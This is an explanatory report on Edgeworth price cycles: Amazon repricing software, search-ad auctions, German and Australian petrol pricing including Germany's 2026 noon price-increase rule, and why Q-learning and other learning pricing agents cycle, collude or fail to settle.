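Musolff argues that a simpler model fits the Amazon cycles better than Maskin and Tirole's. In this model, sellers choose a type of software, set its minimum and maximum prices, and let it run. One seller's program always undercuts the other's. The other program also undercuts until it reaches its minimum price, then resets to its maximum, and the first program follows it back up.

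Suppose 20 minus the price buyers arrive each hour, the product costs nothing, and undercutting lowers the price by $1 an hour. A monopolist would charge $10 and earn $100 an hour. The resetting seller loses an hour of sales each time it resets, so it wants long cycles, but long cycles also take the price further from $10. If π(p) is the total hourly profit at price p, its best cycle satisfies:

π(top) = π(bottom) = (∫ π(p) dp from bottom to top) / (top − bottom + 1)

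The price range should therefore extend above and below $10 until the profit at each end equals the cycle's average, counting the reset hour as zero. Here the price falls from about $13.98 to $6.02 and then jumps back. The resetter earns about $42 an hour on average and the undercutter about $51.50, because the undercutter makes all the sales during each reset. Together they earn about 94% of the monopoly profit. The average price during the fall is $10, the monopoly price. Musolff proves that these two prices are equal whenever profit falls off equally on both sides of the monopoly price.

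The cycle depends on the two programs being different. Two undercutters end up pricing at cost. Two resetters do too, if the steps are small, because either could set a constant price just below the other's minimum, and the other would then keep resetting to a price at which nobody buys. In the example, a constant price just under $6.02 would earn about $84 an hour until the resetting seller changed its settings. The undercutter could earn that too, but its software keeps following the resetter's price back up. A more flexible program or an attentive owner might break the cycle by keeping the lower price.

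Having more sellers can also stop the reset from working. If two sellers are undercutting when a third raises its price, each follows the other's low price instead of the higher one. This fits the weaker effect that Musolff found in markets with many sellers.

The cycle also stops if buyers respond too weakly to small price differences. The resetter then does best by always charging about the monopoly price, with the undercutter one small step below. On Amazon, however, buyers of the Featured Offer are so sensitive to price that a seller can lose more than half its demand when a rival cuts its price by 1%. This puts the marketplace well inside the range where Musolff's model predicts cycles.

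A flat price can be just as profitable as a cycle and is harder to detect. In *Pricing with algorithms* (Lamba and Zhuk, 2022), sellers take turns choosing entire reaction rules, which then respond to each other very quickly. The main model rules out cycles by assumption. Both sellers still earn more than they would under ordinary competition, and at least one eventually earns close to half the monopoly profit or more. If both sellers choose to match the rival's price and the price starts at the monopoly level, it stays there.

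Musolff's model also predicts how a market changes as repricers spread. The first users mostly undercut sellers with fixed prices, so the average price drops. As undercutters increasingly meet each other, resetting becomes more attractive and prices rise again. This prediction assumes that the available tools stay the same, but they may not. In *Pricing Algorithms Out of the Box*, Calzolari and Hanspach (2025) found that the tools on sale already ranged from fixed rules to self-learning programs. Sellers can also use only the strategies that their software's settings allow. Repricer.com, for example, let sellers undercut but not reset.

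### The sawtooth in advertising auctions

Advertisers bid for places beside search results, so competition pushes prices up instead of down. Overture, later part of Yahoo, originally ran these as first-price auctions, in which each advertiser paid its own bid for every click. Under this rule, bids tended to climb in small steps and then suddenly drop.

Suppose two advertisers each value a click at $1. The top place gets 100 clicks a day, the second place gets 50, and the minimum bid is 10 cents. An advertiser in second place can bid the minimum and gain 50 × $0.90, or $45 a day. The top place earns at least that much at any bid up to 55 cents, so the advertisers keep outbidding each other by a cent until one reaches 55 cents. The other then drops to 10 cents. The advertiser on top now needs to bid only 11 cents to stay there, so it drops as well, and the climb begins again.

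The second drop happens because the top bidder pays its own bid, so it wastes 44 cents a click by staying at 55 cents when 11 would keep the top spot. Search companies moved to a second-price rule, under which the top bidder pays roughly the next-highest bid. The top bidder then pays about 11 cents whether it bids 55 or 11, so it has no reason to lower its bid, and both bids can stay where they are.

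The change did not remove every cycle. An advertiser in second place can raise its bid to just below the top bid, which costs it nothing and makes its rival pay more. If the top bid is 80 cents and the other advertiser bids 79, the top place is worth only about $21 a day, so the top bidder would do better in second place and both bids start to move again. *Cyclical Bid Adjustments in Search-Engine Advertising* showed that cycles are possible under either payment rule, and found evidence of them in detailed bidding records from two leading search engines.

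Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, examined Overture's auctions from June 2002 to June 2003. They estimated that Overture's revenue might have been higher if it could have prevented strategic bidding. In a 2005 draft they had written "substantially higher", so the size of the loss is uncertain. They also reported in the draft that strategic bidding persisted at both Overture and Google.

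### Who gains from a cycle

In the advertising example, the advertisers gain when bids collapse and the search company loses. Sellers in a retail cycle earn more than they would in a price war that ends with prices at cost. Maskin and Tirole proved that in any symmetric cycle, two patient firms together earn at least about half the monopoly profit.

Despite the frequent price cuts, buyers do about as badly on average in Musolff's kind of cycle as they would at a constant monopoly price. Economists measure buyers' benefit by consumer surplus, the most they would have paid minus what they did pay. In the example with prices between $6.02 and $13.98, it averages about $49 an hour, compared with $50 at a constant monopoly price and $200 if the price equalled the cost. Buyers who can wait do better, because the price at the bottom of the cycle is less than half the price at the top.

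When sellers reset their prices at night, posted prices overstate the harm to buyers, because few people pay the highest prices. In the typical daily cycle Musolff shows, the price jumps between 2 a.m. and 5 a.m. Chicago time and drops sharply when the day begins.

Sellers who adopt repricers do not always gain. For the 4,035 offers with sales and cost data, Musolff found that sales and profits declined after the repricer was activated, though he warns that these offers are not typical. The net effect on market prices is unclear. If a market's price fell by 9.67% when a seller began undercutting, then rose by 11.4% when a seller began resetting, it would end up less than 1% above where it started. But the two figures come from different sets of products, and the starting price may already have been well above cost.

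## Price cycles at petrol stations and what pricing software changed

Price cycles were rare in the Amazon data, but they are common at petrol stations. In *Detecting Edgeworth Cycles*, Holt, Igami and Scheidegger (2022) had three research assistants look at graphs that each showed one petrol station's daily margins over three months. All three saw a clear cycle in 71% of the graphs from New South Wales and 40% of those from Germany.

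### Why petrol prices cycle so visibly

Petrol of a given grade is nearly the same at every station, so a price difference of a cent or two can attract drivers. Stations show their prices on large signs, which rivals can read as easily as customers, and changing a price costs almost nothing. German stations must also publish each change within five minutes, and drivers can see it on phone apps, according to the German federal government's guide *Fuel tax and petrol station regulations*. Until April 2026, petrol prices in Germany changed up to 22 times a day on average.

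Six companies make 84% of German fuel sales (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026, *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*). A reset spreads easily in such a market because one large chain can raise prices at hundreds of stations at once. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, studied four cities between 2007 and 2010 and found that two chains, Aral and Shell, usually led the increases. According to Holt and colleagues, when one raised its prices, the other followed within three hours in 90% of cases, and three more chains then followed.

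Some repeating patterns have nothing to do with undercutting. A station may charge more at hours when its customers are less willing to shop around, and it could do so even without a rival. Siemroth (2026), in *The Optimal Reset-Hour of a Once-Daily Petrol Price Increase Limit*, calculated that the average German petrol price on weekdays in February 2026 peaked at 187.9 cents a litre around 7 a.m., when commuters need fuel, and reached its low of 178.1 cents around 7 p.m. In Maskin and Tirole's model, firms reset at unpredictable times, so a rise at the same hour every morning looks more like a response to commuters. Both patterns can occur at once. By early 2026, German prices went through seven or eight small cycles a day while falling overall from morning to evening.

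### Detecting a cycle in price data

Economists have no agreed definition of a cycle, so they use rules of thumb. Most of these test for many small price cuts and a few large increases. One widely used test counts a station as cycling if its median daily price change is clearly negative, because its prices then fall on most days and must recover in a few jumps. The economists David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos counted the jumps directly in Western Australia, requiring at least four increases of more than 6 Australian cents a litre in a quarter.

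Holt and colleagues compared ten methods, including these two, with their assistants' labels for almost 70,000 graphs. In Western Australia, where cycles are regular, nine of the ten agreed with the labels at least 89% of the time. In Germany, five of them agreed only about 60% of the time. About 60% of the German graphs did not count as cycling, so a program that always answered "no cycle" would have scored the same, and these five methods came close to doing that. The best method, a neural network that also used the results of the simpler tests, reached about 80%.

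The assistants often disagreed with each other too. For 38% of the German graphs, only one or two of the three saw a clear cycle, so no method could have matched all three assistants on those graphs.

The method used to identify price cycles can reverse a study's conclusion about whether they go with higher or lower margins. Based on the human labels, margins in Western Australia were higher where prices cycled (11.86 Australian cents a litre) than where they did not (9.47), while margins in Germany were lower where prices cycled. But three of the four older tests found significantly higher margins at cycling stations in the same German data. All these tests also used one price per station per day, so they would miss any cycle that finishes within hours.

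### How retailers came to move together

Stations in Western Australia must keep each price fixed for 24 hours, but prices there still move in cycles of one or two weeks. In *Learning to Coordinate* (2019), Byrne and de Roos used 15 years of prices from every station in Perth, the state capital, to trace how the market became coordinated over about three years. The dominant retailers led price increases and experimented with price changes until their rivals knew what to expect, and margins rose.

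UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* describes Byrne's later study of seven years of prices in Melbourne. Six large retailers there subscribed to Informed Sources, a private platform that shared their station prices. Byrne concludes that they used it to negotiate coordinated pricing, which lifted margins by about 30% over the period.

Retailers in both cities coordinated by monitoring and responding to one another's prices, without needing a program that learns. Software could make them respond faster, and the effects of this could be observed in Germany.

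### Margins after German stations adopted pricing software

Harrington (2024) argues that outside developers had good reason to enter this market because petrol pricing is complicated enough to leave room for a better pricing rule. One developer, a2i Systems, found many customers in Germany, where such software became widely available in 2017. Developers say their programs learn from past prices, sales and costs, and that most stations let them run without human intervention.

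Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, measured what happened to margins. Nobody publishes a list of stations that use the software, so they inferred adoption from behaviour. They looked for a structural break, a sudden and lasting change, in four measures for each station:

- the number of price changes a day
- the speed of its response to competitors' price changes
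- its response to changes in the price of crude oil
- its response to local weather

For each measure, the researchers picked the week with the strongest evidence of a break. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these weeks fell within a four-week period. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four researchers, report in their summary, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, that about 20% of stations met this test and that most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017.

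A station might buy pricing software precisely when its local market is changing, so comparing adopters with other stations would not isolate the software's effect. The study therefore used an instrument, a factor that makes adoption more likely but should not otherwise affect the station's margin. The instrument was the decision by the brand's headquarters to support the software, for example by subsidising it. Headquarters do not announce these decisions, so the study used the share of the brand's stations that had adopted the software as a proxy.

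Adoption raised margins by roughly 15% on average, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. An earlier draft listed under Assad's name gave increases of 9% on average and 28% in two-station markets where both adopted. The size of the effect is uncertain, but the pattern was the same in both versions.

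The comparison with monopoly stations helps rule out the explanation that the software only forecast demand better, since that should have raised margins at those stations too. More likely, the software changed how competing stations reacted to each other. After every station in a market had adopted it, stations became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting their own prices, but no more likely to follow a price increase.

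Fast matching takes away the reward for undercutting. Suppose two stations each sell 100 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents a litre, earning €10 an hour. One cuts its price by a cent, gains 50 litres an hour from its rival and earns €13.50 an hour. If the rival takes two hours to match, the cut earns the first station an extra €7. Both stations then earn €9 an hour, so the cut pays off unless prices stay at the new level for more than seven hours after the match. If the rival matches in five minutes, the first station gains only 29 cents, which it loses to the lower margin in the next 18 minutes.

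The same reasoning may explain why one adopter is not enough. Its slow rival has little to gain from cutting prices, but the adopter can still undercut the rival profitably. Clark and Ershov compare the immediate matching to how a cartel punishes price cuts, but they say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the brands or software firms.

### The weakness of inferred adoption

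A structural break can have causes other than software. A new pricing policy or a local price war would also change how often a station changes its price and how quickly it responds to rivals. The cluster of breaks in 2017 supports the software explanation, but anything else that large brands changed that summer would also have produced a cluster. The instrument has the same problem, because if a headquarters changed its pricing policy when it introduced the software, the estimated effect of the software would include the effect of the new policy.

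Two of the four measures used to identify adopters also overlap with the outcomes being studied, because stations that suddenly changed prices more often or responded faster were more likely to count as adopters. The study is therefore not independent evidence that software makes prices change more often, and its finding of a faster response to price cuts follows partly from the definition of adoption. The findings that margins rose and that the response to price increases did not change do not follow from that definition.

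*Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) uses Swedish data from 2021 to 2023 that record which program each station used and when. Three of the four major chains used rule-based programs from outside suppliers, but only a handful of stations used AI. Those few stations changed their prices far more often after switching to AI. Their margins were somewhat lower on average, though they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak in demand. In markets with two stations, programs responded to price cuts faster than human managers did.

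The Swedish results support the German finding on fast reactions but not the one on margins. Both studies can be right, because the Swedish sample had only a handful of stations, and most of them probably faced rivals without AI, in which case Assad and colleagues would not expect margins to rise either. Friberg's finding that AI stations change prices more often is the more direct evidence on cycle frequency, but more price changes do not necessarily mean more cycles. In Germany the number of cycles per day grew from one to seven or eight while software spread, but nobody has shown how much of that growth the software caused.

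### Increases only at noon

On 1 April 2026, after the Iran war had driven up fuel prices, Germany limited petrol stations to one price increase a day, at noon, with fines of up to €100,000 for violations. Stations can still undercut each other at any time, but everyone now knows when the day's only reset can happen. The stations, their software and their customers stayed the same, so the rule comes close to an experiment on the structure of the feedback loop.

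Price cycles became fewer and larger. Jung and colleagues counted one daily price peak instead of seven or eight. The government's first assessment put the number of price changes at six or seven a day, according to Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*. The motoring association ADAC analysed prices at more than 14,000 stations and found record gaps between the highest and lowest price of an average day, as dpa's *Germany sees record swings in fuel prices under new rules* (2026) reported in June.

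| Measure | Before the rule | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Price peaks a day | 7 to 8 | 1 |
| Price changes a day | up to 22 | 6 to 7 |
| Daily gap, E10 petrol | 12.5 cents a litre (record, May 2025) | 14.6 cents |
| Daily gap, diesel | 16.7 cents a litre (record, May 2022) | 18.4 cents |

The Bundeskartellamt's *Weitergabe der Energiesteuersenkung* (2026) credited the rule with clearly fewer price fluctuations, a month after ADAC had complained of record ones. Both claims can be true because the authority was referring to how often prices changed, while ADAC was referring to how much they changed. A driver who fills a 50-litre tank with E10 just before noon now saves €7.30 compared with the most expensive time of day.

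### What happened to margins

Jung and colleagues, from the research institutes ZEW in Mannheim and DICE in Düsseldorf, published the first evaluation in April 2026. They defined the margin as the retail price without taxes and fees, minus the three-day average wholesale price in the Amsterdam, Rotterdam and Antwerp region. They compared margins at almost 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after the rule began, allowing for trends, weekdays and holidays.

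Petrol margins rose by 5.7 to 6.4 cents a litre, depending on the specification. The increase peaked at about 8 cents in the first week and then settled slightly below 6. It was about 0.8 cents smaller at large chains than at small and independent brands, perhaps because large chains expect more attention from regulators.

The estimates for diesel ranged from 2.3 to 3.1 cents and were not statistically significant. Diesel margins had varied so much before April that, with all controls included, the data were consistent with anything from a fall of about 3 cents to a rise of about 7 cents.

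The lack of a comparison group weakens the petrol result. The rule applied to every station in the country from the same day, so margins can only be compared with how they would have developed if the March pattern had continued. The 423,823 observations come from just 29 days, which included Easter and a war that was moving oil prices. Stricter competition rules for fuel companies took effect on the same day as the noon rule. In ZEW's *The 12 O'Clock Fuel Regulation* (2026), co-author Jacob Schildknecht notes that petrol prices had been slower than diesel prices to adjust to the war. Some of the April increase may therefore have been a delayed reaction that would have happened without the rule. Against this, petrol margins moved by only about 2 cents either way in the two weeks before the rule, though that is a short period.

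The evaluation describes margins as lower in the morning, but its hourly estimates measure each hour's change against the change at midnight. The change at 7 a.m. was about 5 cents lower than the change at midnight, and the change at noon was about 4 cents higher. If margins at midnight rose by about as much as the average, they hardly changed at 7 a.m. and rose by around 10 cents at noon. *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation* (Denter, 2026) compares pump prices over similar periods and finds them higher in every hour of the day, although crude oil was about a cent a litre cheaper. Drivers who bought fuel early in the morning seem to have avoided most of the increase without gaining from the rule.

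### Why fewer cycles need not mean lower prices

The average price depends on how high each reset goes and how far prices then fall, not on the number of resets. If prices fall steadily from 190 cents to 180, the average is 185 cents whether this happens once or eight times a day. If a single daily reset goes to 196 cents instead and prices fall steadily to 180, the average is 188.

The noon rule gives good reason to expect a higher reset. It removes most of the risk of raising prices first, because every station can raise its price at the same moment and expects the others to do so. A station that sets its price too high can also cut it a minute later, while one that sets it too low has to wait until the next day to raise it.

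A price cut also becomes harder to reverse. Before April, a station in a price war could try to end it within hours by raising its price and hoping that others would follow. Now no station can raise its price before noon, so each has more reason to hesitate before starting a price war.

Denter uses a model with one station and two periods to isolate the effect of a station's fear of being stuck with a low price. Under the rule, the station may choose any price in the first period but cannot raise it in the second. Suppose it has no costs and would ideally charge €3 when demand is low and €5 when demand is high, and that both are equally likely in the second period. If demand is low in the first period, the station charges €3.67 rather than €3 because it could not raise its price if demand picked up. If demand then picks up, customers pay €3.67 instead of €5. The average price over both periods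 is €3.50 with or without the rule, and buyers are better off overall.

The average price rises in this model only if high demand is likely enough and far enough above low demand. The station then charges the full high price from the start and, under Denter's assumptions, sells nothing while demand is low. Real petrol stations don't price themselves out of all sales in this way, so the model shows why prices start high after noon but is weak support for a higher average. The model also leaves out competition, which Denter names as an open question.

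Siemroth's model adds competition between two stations, with some customers who compare prices and some who don't. A station would like to charge commuters more at 7 a.m., but with an 11 a.m. reset, any evening price cut would still apply the next morning. The stations therefore hold one price all day, and the average price is the lowest that any reset hour can achieve. Siemroth published this in March, before the rule began, and noted that Austria's noon reset was close to the best hour.

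German prices still vary over the day. They peak after noon and are lowest between 7 a.m. and noon, when the least price-sensitive customers are on the road. In Siemroth's model, stations would never let prices keep falling into the morning rush. Undercutting could produce such a fall regardless of who is buying. If undercutting is the cause, the rule has merged many short Edgeworth cycles into one long cycle.

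### Austria's record and the future of the German rule

Austria has limited petrol stations to one price increase a day since 2011, and the evidence on the rule's effects is mixed. Becker, Pfeifer and Schweikert (2021) estimated what prices would have been without the rule and found that it had lowered them, especially for petrol. Siemroth reports that a 2017 study by Dewenter and colleagues also found lower prices, while more recent work suggests that the early reduction may have partly worn off. However, in laboratory markets that Haucap and Müller ran in 2012, the rule tended to raise prices and profits, and Obradovits used a model in 2014 to show how it could harm consumers. Jung and colleagues call the Austrian evidence inconclusive, citing Becker's study, although both Siemroth and Denter describe that study as finding a price reduction.

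Even a clear success in Austria would not necessarily carry over to Germany, because the two countries publish prices differently. Austria publishes the prices of only the cheaper half of stations, so a station has to be cheap to be listed. Germany publishes every station's prices, so being in the cheaper half does not determine whether a station is listed.

In September 2026, ADAC called for Germany to abolish the noon rule because it had not lowered prices and had widened the daily gap. Rhein-Zeitung's *ADAC fordert Abschaffung der 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen* (2026) reported that the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research had also judged the rule negatively. ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) reported that the question had reached the Bundesrat, the chamber of parliament that represents the federal states. In early October the rule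 was still in force, and the Bundeskartellamt had fully automated the reporting of possible violations. The government must publish its own evaluation after the first year.

That evaluation will have to separate the effect of the rule from the effects of several other changes. Petrol cost 18.2 cents a litre more on average in the third quarter than in the second, while crude oil became 2.7 cents cheaper, according to the Bundeskartellamt's *Quartalsbericht der Markttransparenzstelle für Kraftstoffe veröffentlicht* (2026). But low water on the Rhine had disrupted supplies in western Germany. A temporary fuel tax cut followed on 1 October, and the government plans a cap on fuel prices. Andreas Mundt, head of the Bundeskartellamt, warned that if the cap is too high, stations may all price at the cap instead of undercutting each other.

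## Why learning pricing agents cycle or fail to settle

A repricer follows a reaction rule its owner chose, while a reinforcement-learning agent works out its own rule by trying prices, recording what they earn and revising the rule as results come in. When two such learning agents compete, each one's results depend on a rule the other is still revising. Prices may settle, repeat a cycle or wander unpredictably.

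### One step of Q-learning

Q-learning is the simplest common method, and most simulation studies of learning sellers use it. The agent keeps a table of Q-values. Each one estimates the agent's total earnings if it charges a certain price now and the best-looking price from then on, with later profits discounted. After each round the agent updates only the value of the price it has just charged:

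new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × highest value in the table)

The learning rate α is the weight on the newest result, and δ is the discount factor. The agent usually charges the price with the highest value, but occasionally it explores by picking a price at random. Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing*, set α at 0.15 and let exploration fade over time, which is a common choice.

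Suppose two sellers face the demand from Maskin and Tirole's example, where the number of buyers is 6 minus the price and the cheaper seller gets them all. The product costs nothing to make. Here the sellers set prices at the same time and can choose only $1, $2 or $3. If both charge $3, each earns $4.50 a round. With δ at 0.9, earning that forever is worth 4.50/(1 − 0.9), or $45. Both sellers' tables hold $45 for a price of $3 and $40 for a price of $2.

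Seller B now explores and charges $2 while A stays at $3. B earns $8 and A earns nothing. The updates are:

B's value for $2 = 0.85 × 40 + 0.15 × (8 + 0.9 × 45) = $41.28

A's value for $3 = 0.85 × 45 + 0.15 × (0 + 0.9 × 45) = $44.33

The undercut earned B $3.50 more than matching would have, but $3 still has the highest value in both tables, so both sellers charge $3 in the next round. B needs six such undercuts before $2 has the higher value in its table. B then charges $2 every round, and A's value for $3 falls by 1.5% each time A sells nothing, until A cuts its price too.

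These agents are memoryless, meaning their tables take no account of earlier prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), whose simulations made the subject prominent, gave each agent a separate set of values for every possible pair of prices in the previous round. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 pairs and 15 values for each, so each table holds 3,375 values.

### Why the usual guarantee lapses

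Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that a single Q-learning agent will eventually find the best action if its environment stays the same, it keeps trying every action, and its learning rates are suitable. Wang and Ye note that no general result of this kind exists for agents whose profits depend on each other.

In the example, B's table holds $45 for a price of $3, which was correct while A charged $3. Once A has moved to $2, B would earn nothing at $3, but the table still holds $45 because B has not charged $3 since. If the table's value for a price of $2 later drops below $45, B returns to $3 and sells nothing.

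Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025), in *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, describe the slow updating of Q-learning agents as an unintended delay. An agent's estimate of a price's value takes about 1/α updates to catch up with a change, where α is the learning rate, or about seven updates when α is 0.15. But the agent updates an estimate only when it uses that price, so its estimate for a rarely used price can be thousands of rounds out of date. Learning agents can therefore overshoot, as fixed rules do when they act on old prices.

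Prices can also cycle after the agents have stopped learning, if their final pricing rules produce a repeating sequence of prices. Switching off learning would therefore end only the cycles caused by rules that keep changing.

### Undercutting that nobody programmed

In simulations published in 2000, Jeffrey Kephart and Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained two identical "pricebots" with Q-learning. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cite that work as showing that the pricebots could reach an equilibrium. Kephart and Tesauro also found that the two could end up with different pricing rules that never fully settled. They called this pseudo-convergence because the remaining errors in the learned values were small, so someone who checked only the size of the errors would have concluded that learning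 had finished.

Klein (2021) had Q-learning sellers take turns setting prices, as in Maskin and Tirole's model. When only a few prices were available, the sellers tended to settle on one high price. As he allowed more prices, they increasingly undercut each other step by step and then returned to a high price. A plausible reason is that when prices are far apart, even the smallest undercut gives up a lot of margin. The cycles came from pricing rules the sellers had already learned, so they would have continued with learning switched off.

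Xu and Zhao (2026) explain in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* how similar cycles can arise while the rules are still changing. In the three-price example, suppose an agent's table lists a value of $45 for charging $3. The agent tries $1 once, and its rival happens to charge $1 too. The agent earns $2.50, but the update moves the value for charging $1 towards 2.50 + 0.9 × 45, or $43, because the formula calculates future profit as if the agent will return to $3 in the next round. If both sellers stayed at $1, that price would be worth only $25 to each, so occasional trials make low prices look better than they are.

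When undercutting later brings both sellers down to $1, the inflated value of $1 falls each round until $2 or $3 looks better. Both sellers then raise their prices and start undercutting again. The prices would resemble an Edgeworth cycle, but the learned values do not return to where they were, because each rebound leaves the value of some abandoned low price lower than before. Xu and Zhao prove that, without further exploration, prices must eventually stop changing, though possibly at a high level.

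If both agents keep exploring, even rarely, only the competitive price persists in the long run. At that price, $1 in the example, neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing its own price alone. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium.

Reaching the competitive price can take an extremely long time because exploration also restores the inflated values. Each trial of an unprofitable low price can undo some of the progress, so the market drifts back and forth like a random walk. In the simulations, the time to reach the competitive price grew faster than exponentially as δ rose. It became manageable when Xu and Zhao stopped at least one seller from exploring unprofitable prices. Their proof therefore establishes where two patient agents would end up, but it is of very little use for predicting the prices buyers would see in a market that lasts only years.

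### When the rules have settled but prices have not

Calvano and colleagues counted a run as converged once each agent's preferred price, for every pair of previous prices, had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds in a row. Wang and Ye used the same test and stopped any run that had not passed it after a billion rounds.

This test checks the agents' rules rather than their prices. With 225 possible price pairs and no exploration, some pair must recur within 225 rounds, and the path repeats from then on. A converged run therefore ends either at constant prices or in a cycle. Wang and Ye trace the price path the final rules produce and average the profits along it. This is a sensible way to measure profit, but constant prices and a cycle can give the same average.

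Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested soft actor-critic, a more modern method in which one neural network estimates how much each price is worth and another uses those estimates to set prices. The agent can choose any price within a range, and each result also changes its estimates for nearby prices. Frick ran 100 simulations of 50,000 rounds with two sellers, then switched off learning and exploration.

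None of the runs ended in a price cycle. When Frick forced one seller to cut its price for a single round, prices in about half the runs then alternated between higher and lower from round to round, but the swings were small and faded. He likens this to the cycles that Calvano and colleagues reported.

Markets that recovered from small disturbances did not always recover from large ones. Frick maps the two sellers' final pricing rules from one run and finds two resting points, one at a high price and one near the competitive price. After a small price cut, the sellers gradually returned to the high price, but a large cut sent them to the low one. Other runs had either one or two resting points. In a market with two, a brief shock could change the price permanently, even though neither seller's rule had changed.

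Frick's results are less informative about agents that are still learning. At the end of training, only 36% of the tested price cuts were unprofitable for the seller that made them, compared with 41% after 10,000 rounds and 29% after 30,000. In most cases an agent that kept learning could still have found a better reply, so its rule might have changed further. But the typical gain was only hundredths of a percent, which gives an agent very little to learn from.

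### Chaos

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting point grow into completely different paths, even though nothing random happens. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer showed in 2002 that learning can be chaotic in a game as simple as rock-paper-scissors. In their model, two players chose each move more often when it had done well. When one player's gain was the other's loss, the frequencies of the three moves kept changing from some starting points without settling or repeating.

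In rock-paper-scissors, every move loses to another, so no single move is best. Price competition can have the same structure when no seller can serve the whole market, as in Edgeworth's original explanation of price cycles. The best reply to a high price is to undercut it slightly, but once prices are close to cost, the best reply is to charge a high price and sell to the customers the rival cannot supply.

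Galla and Farmer (2013) studied how common chaos is in randomly generated two-player games with dozens of possible moves. They varied how far the players' interests were opposed and how long the players remembered past results. Learning settled at a single point when players forgot quickly. With long memories, it settled at one of many points if the players' interests were aligned, but was often chaotic if they were opposed.

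Forgetting past results pulls players back towards trying all moves equally, much as the cost anchor in a repricing rule pulls prices back towards cost. When players have long memories, small differences in past results add up to strong preferences, which an opponent can exploit. If their interests are opposed, each change that helps one player hurts the other, who then changes in response.

Sellers' interests are only partly opposed, since both gain when prices rise. In *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026) note that learning in random games can cycle or become chaotic, but that price competition has much more structure than a random game. The random-game results show that ordinary learning methods can produce chaos, but not how often this would happen between shops.

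Automated advertising comes closer to a real market. Renato Paes Leme and colleagues (2024) modelled programs that bid for ads on behalf of advertisers who want a minimum return on their spending. Each program bids more when the return is above the minimum and less when it is below. The bids could have two resting points, cycle, or follow a path that never exactly repeated, depending on which advertisers competed in which auctions.

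A path that never repeats is not necessarily chaotic, because nearby paths may stay close. But Leme and colleagues also proved that networks of these programs can reproduce linear systems like those that describe fixed pricing rules. An advertising market can therefore contain the same kinds of unstable loops, even though every bidder pursues an ordinary spending target.

### Learning methods that do settle

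Bichler and colleagues prove that a broad class of learning methods does reach the competitive price or one next to it. These methods, called mean-based, almost never choose a price whose average profit so far is clearly lower than another's. The proof covers sellers with identical costs and a limited set of prices, under three standard models of demand.

The three-price example shows why this works. A price of $3 never earns more than $2, and it earns less whenever the rival charges $2 or $3. Once both sellers have dropped $3, a price of $2 always earns less than $1, so they drop that too. Dropping each price makes the next-highest one unattractive, and the process cannot reverse.

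Simulations by Bichler and colleagues suggest that many other methods also settle. The main exceptions were Q-learning and UCB, a method that favours prices it has seldom tried. These two kept prices high only when a few sellers all used identical versions. When sellers used different methods, prices quickly reached the competitive level.

In *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (Light and Wang, 2026), each seller varies its price slightly around a central value, estimates how its sales respond, and moves the central price part or all of the way towards the best price according to that estimate. Light and Wang prove that prices settle under several conditions. The most important is a stability condition, which limits how much each seller's estimated best price changes when current prices change. If each current price, including the seller's own, is raised separately by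 $1, the resulting changes in that seller's estimated best price must add up to less than $1, ignoring their signs. This must hold for every seller at every set of prices. In economic terms, a seller's own price must affect its sales strongly enough compared with rivals' prices, and demand must not curve too sharply.

Suppose each of two sellers loses 10 customers when it raises its price by $1 and gains 6 when its rival does. If the sellers test prices independently, a $1 rise in the rival's price raises a seller's estimated best price by 30 cents, so the condition holds easily. But if both use the same software, which tests higher prices for both at the same time, a seller that does not observe its rival's price sees a loss of only 4 customers per dollar. It underestimates how sensitive its customers are to price and overcorrects.

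The total in the condition is then $1.50. If both sellers move all the way to their estimated best prices, the gap between their prices changes sign and grows by half in every round. It shrinks if they move less than 80% of the way. Light and Wang consider shared timing plausible because repricing companies update many clients' prices on common schedules.

### Learning speed and exploration

Faster learning shortens some cycles and removes others, depending on what the agents learn about the options they did not choose. Carissimo and colleagues studied this in a traffic game with 100 memoryless Q-learning drivers, where overusing a shortcut harms all drivers much as undercutting harms all sellers. The two ordinary routes each take 1.5 units of time if the drivers split evenly between them. The shortcut tempts each driver individually, but it takes 2 units if everyone uses it.

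Over 100,000 rounds, the drivers explored 1% of the time. Travel times fell suddenly as drivers spread out over the ordinary routes, then rose as they drifted back to the shortcut. These cycles were short and lopsided with a learning rate of 0.7, but long with a rate of 0.01, with flat stretches in which nearly everyone took the shortcut. When the drivers also learnt the travel times of the routes they had not taken, as quickly as those of their own route, the cycles could disappear. This supports the explanation that outdated values cause the cycles.

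Average travel times were shortest with learning rates between about 0.6 and 0.8, where the cycles were fastest. But if everybody else used 0.6, a single driver did better with a rate near 0.01. No common learning rate was stable, since any driver could gain by choosing a different one. Studies that give all agents identical settings may therefore find cycles that would stop if each owner chose its own. It is uncertain how far this applies to prices, because a driver in a crowd of 100 affects the others much less than one of two sellers does.

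*Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) models a market in which two firms choose how fast their pricing programs learn. Each firm can charge a high or a low price, and its program shifts gradually towards whichever earns more. The low price always earns more, so both firms end up charging it at any learning speed, but they care about the profits they earn before then.

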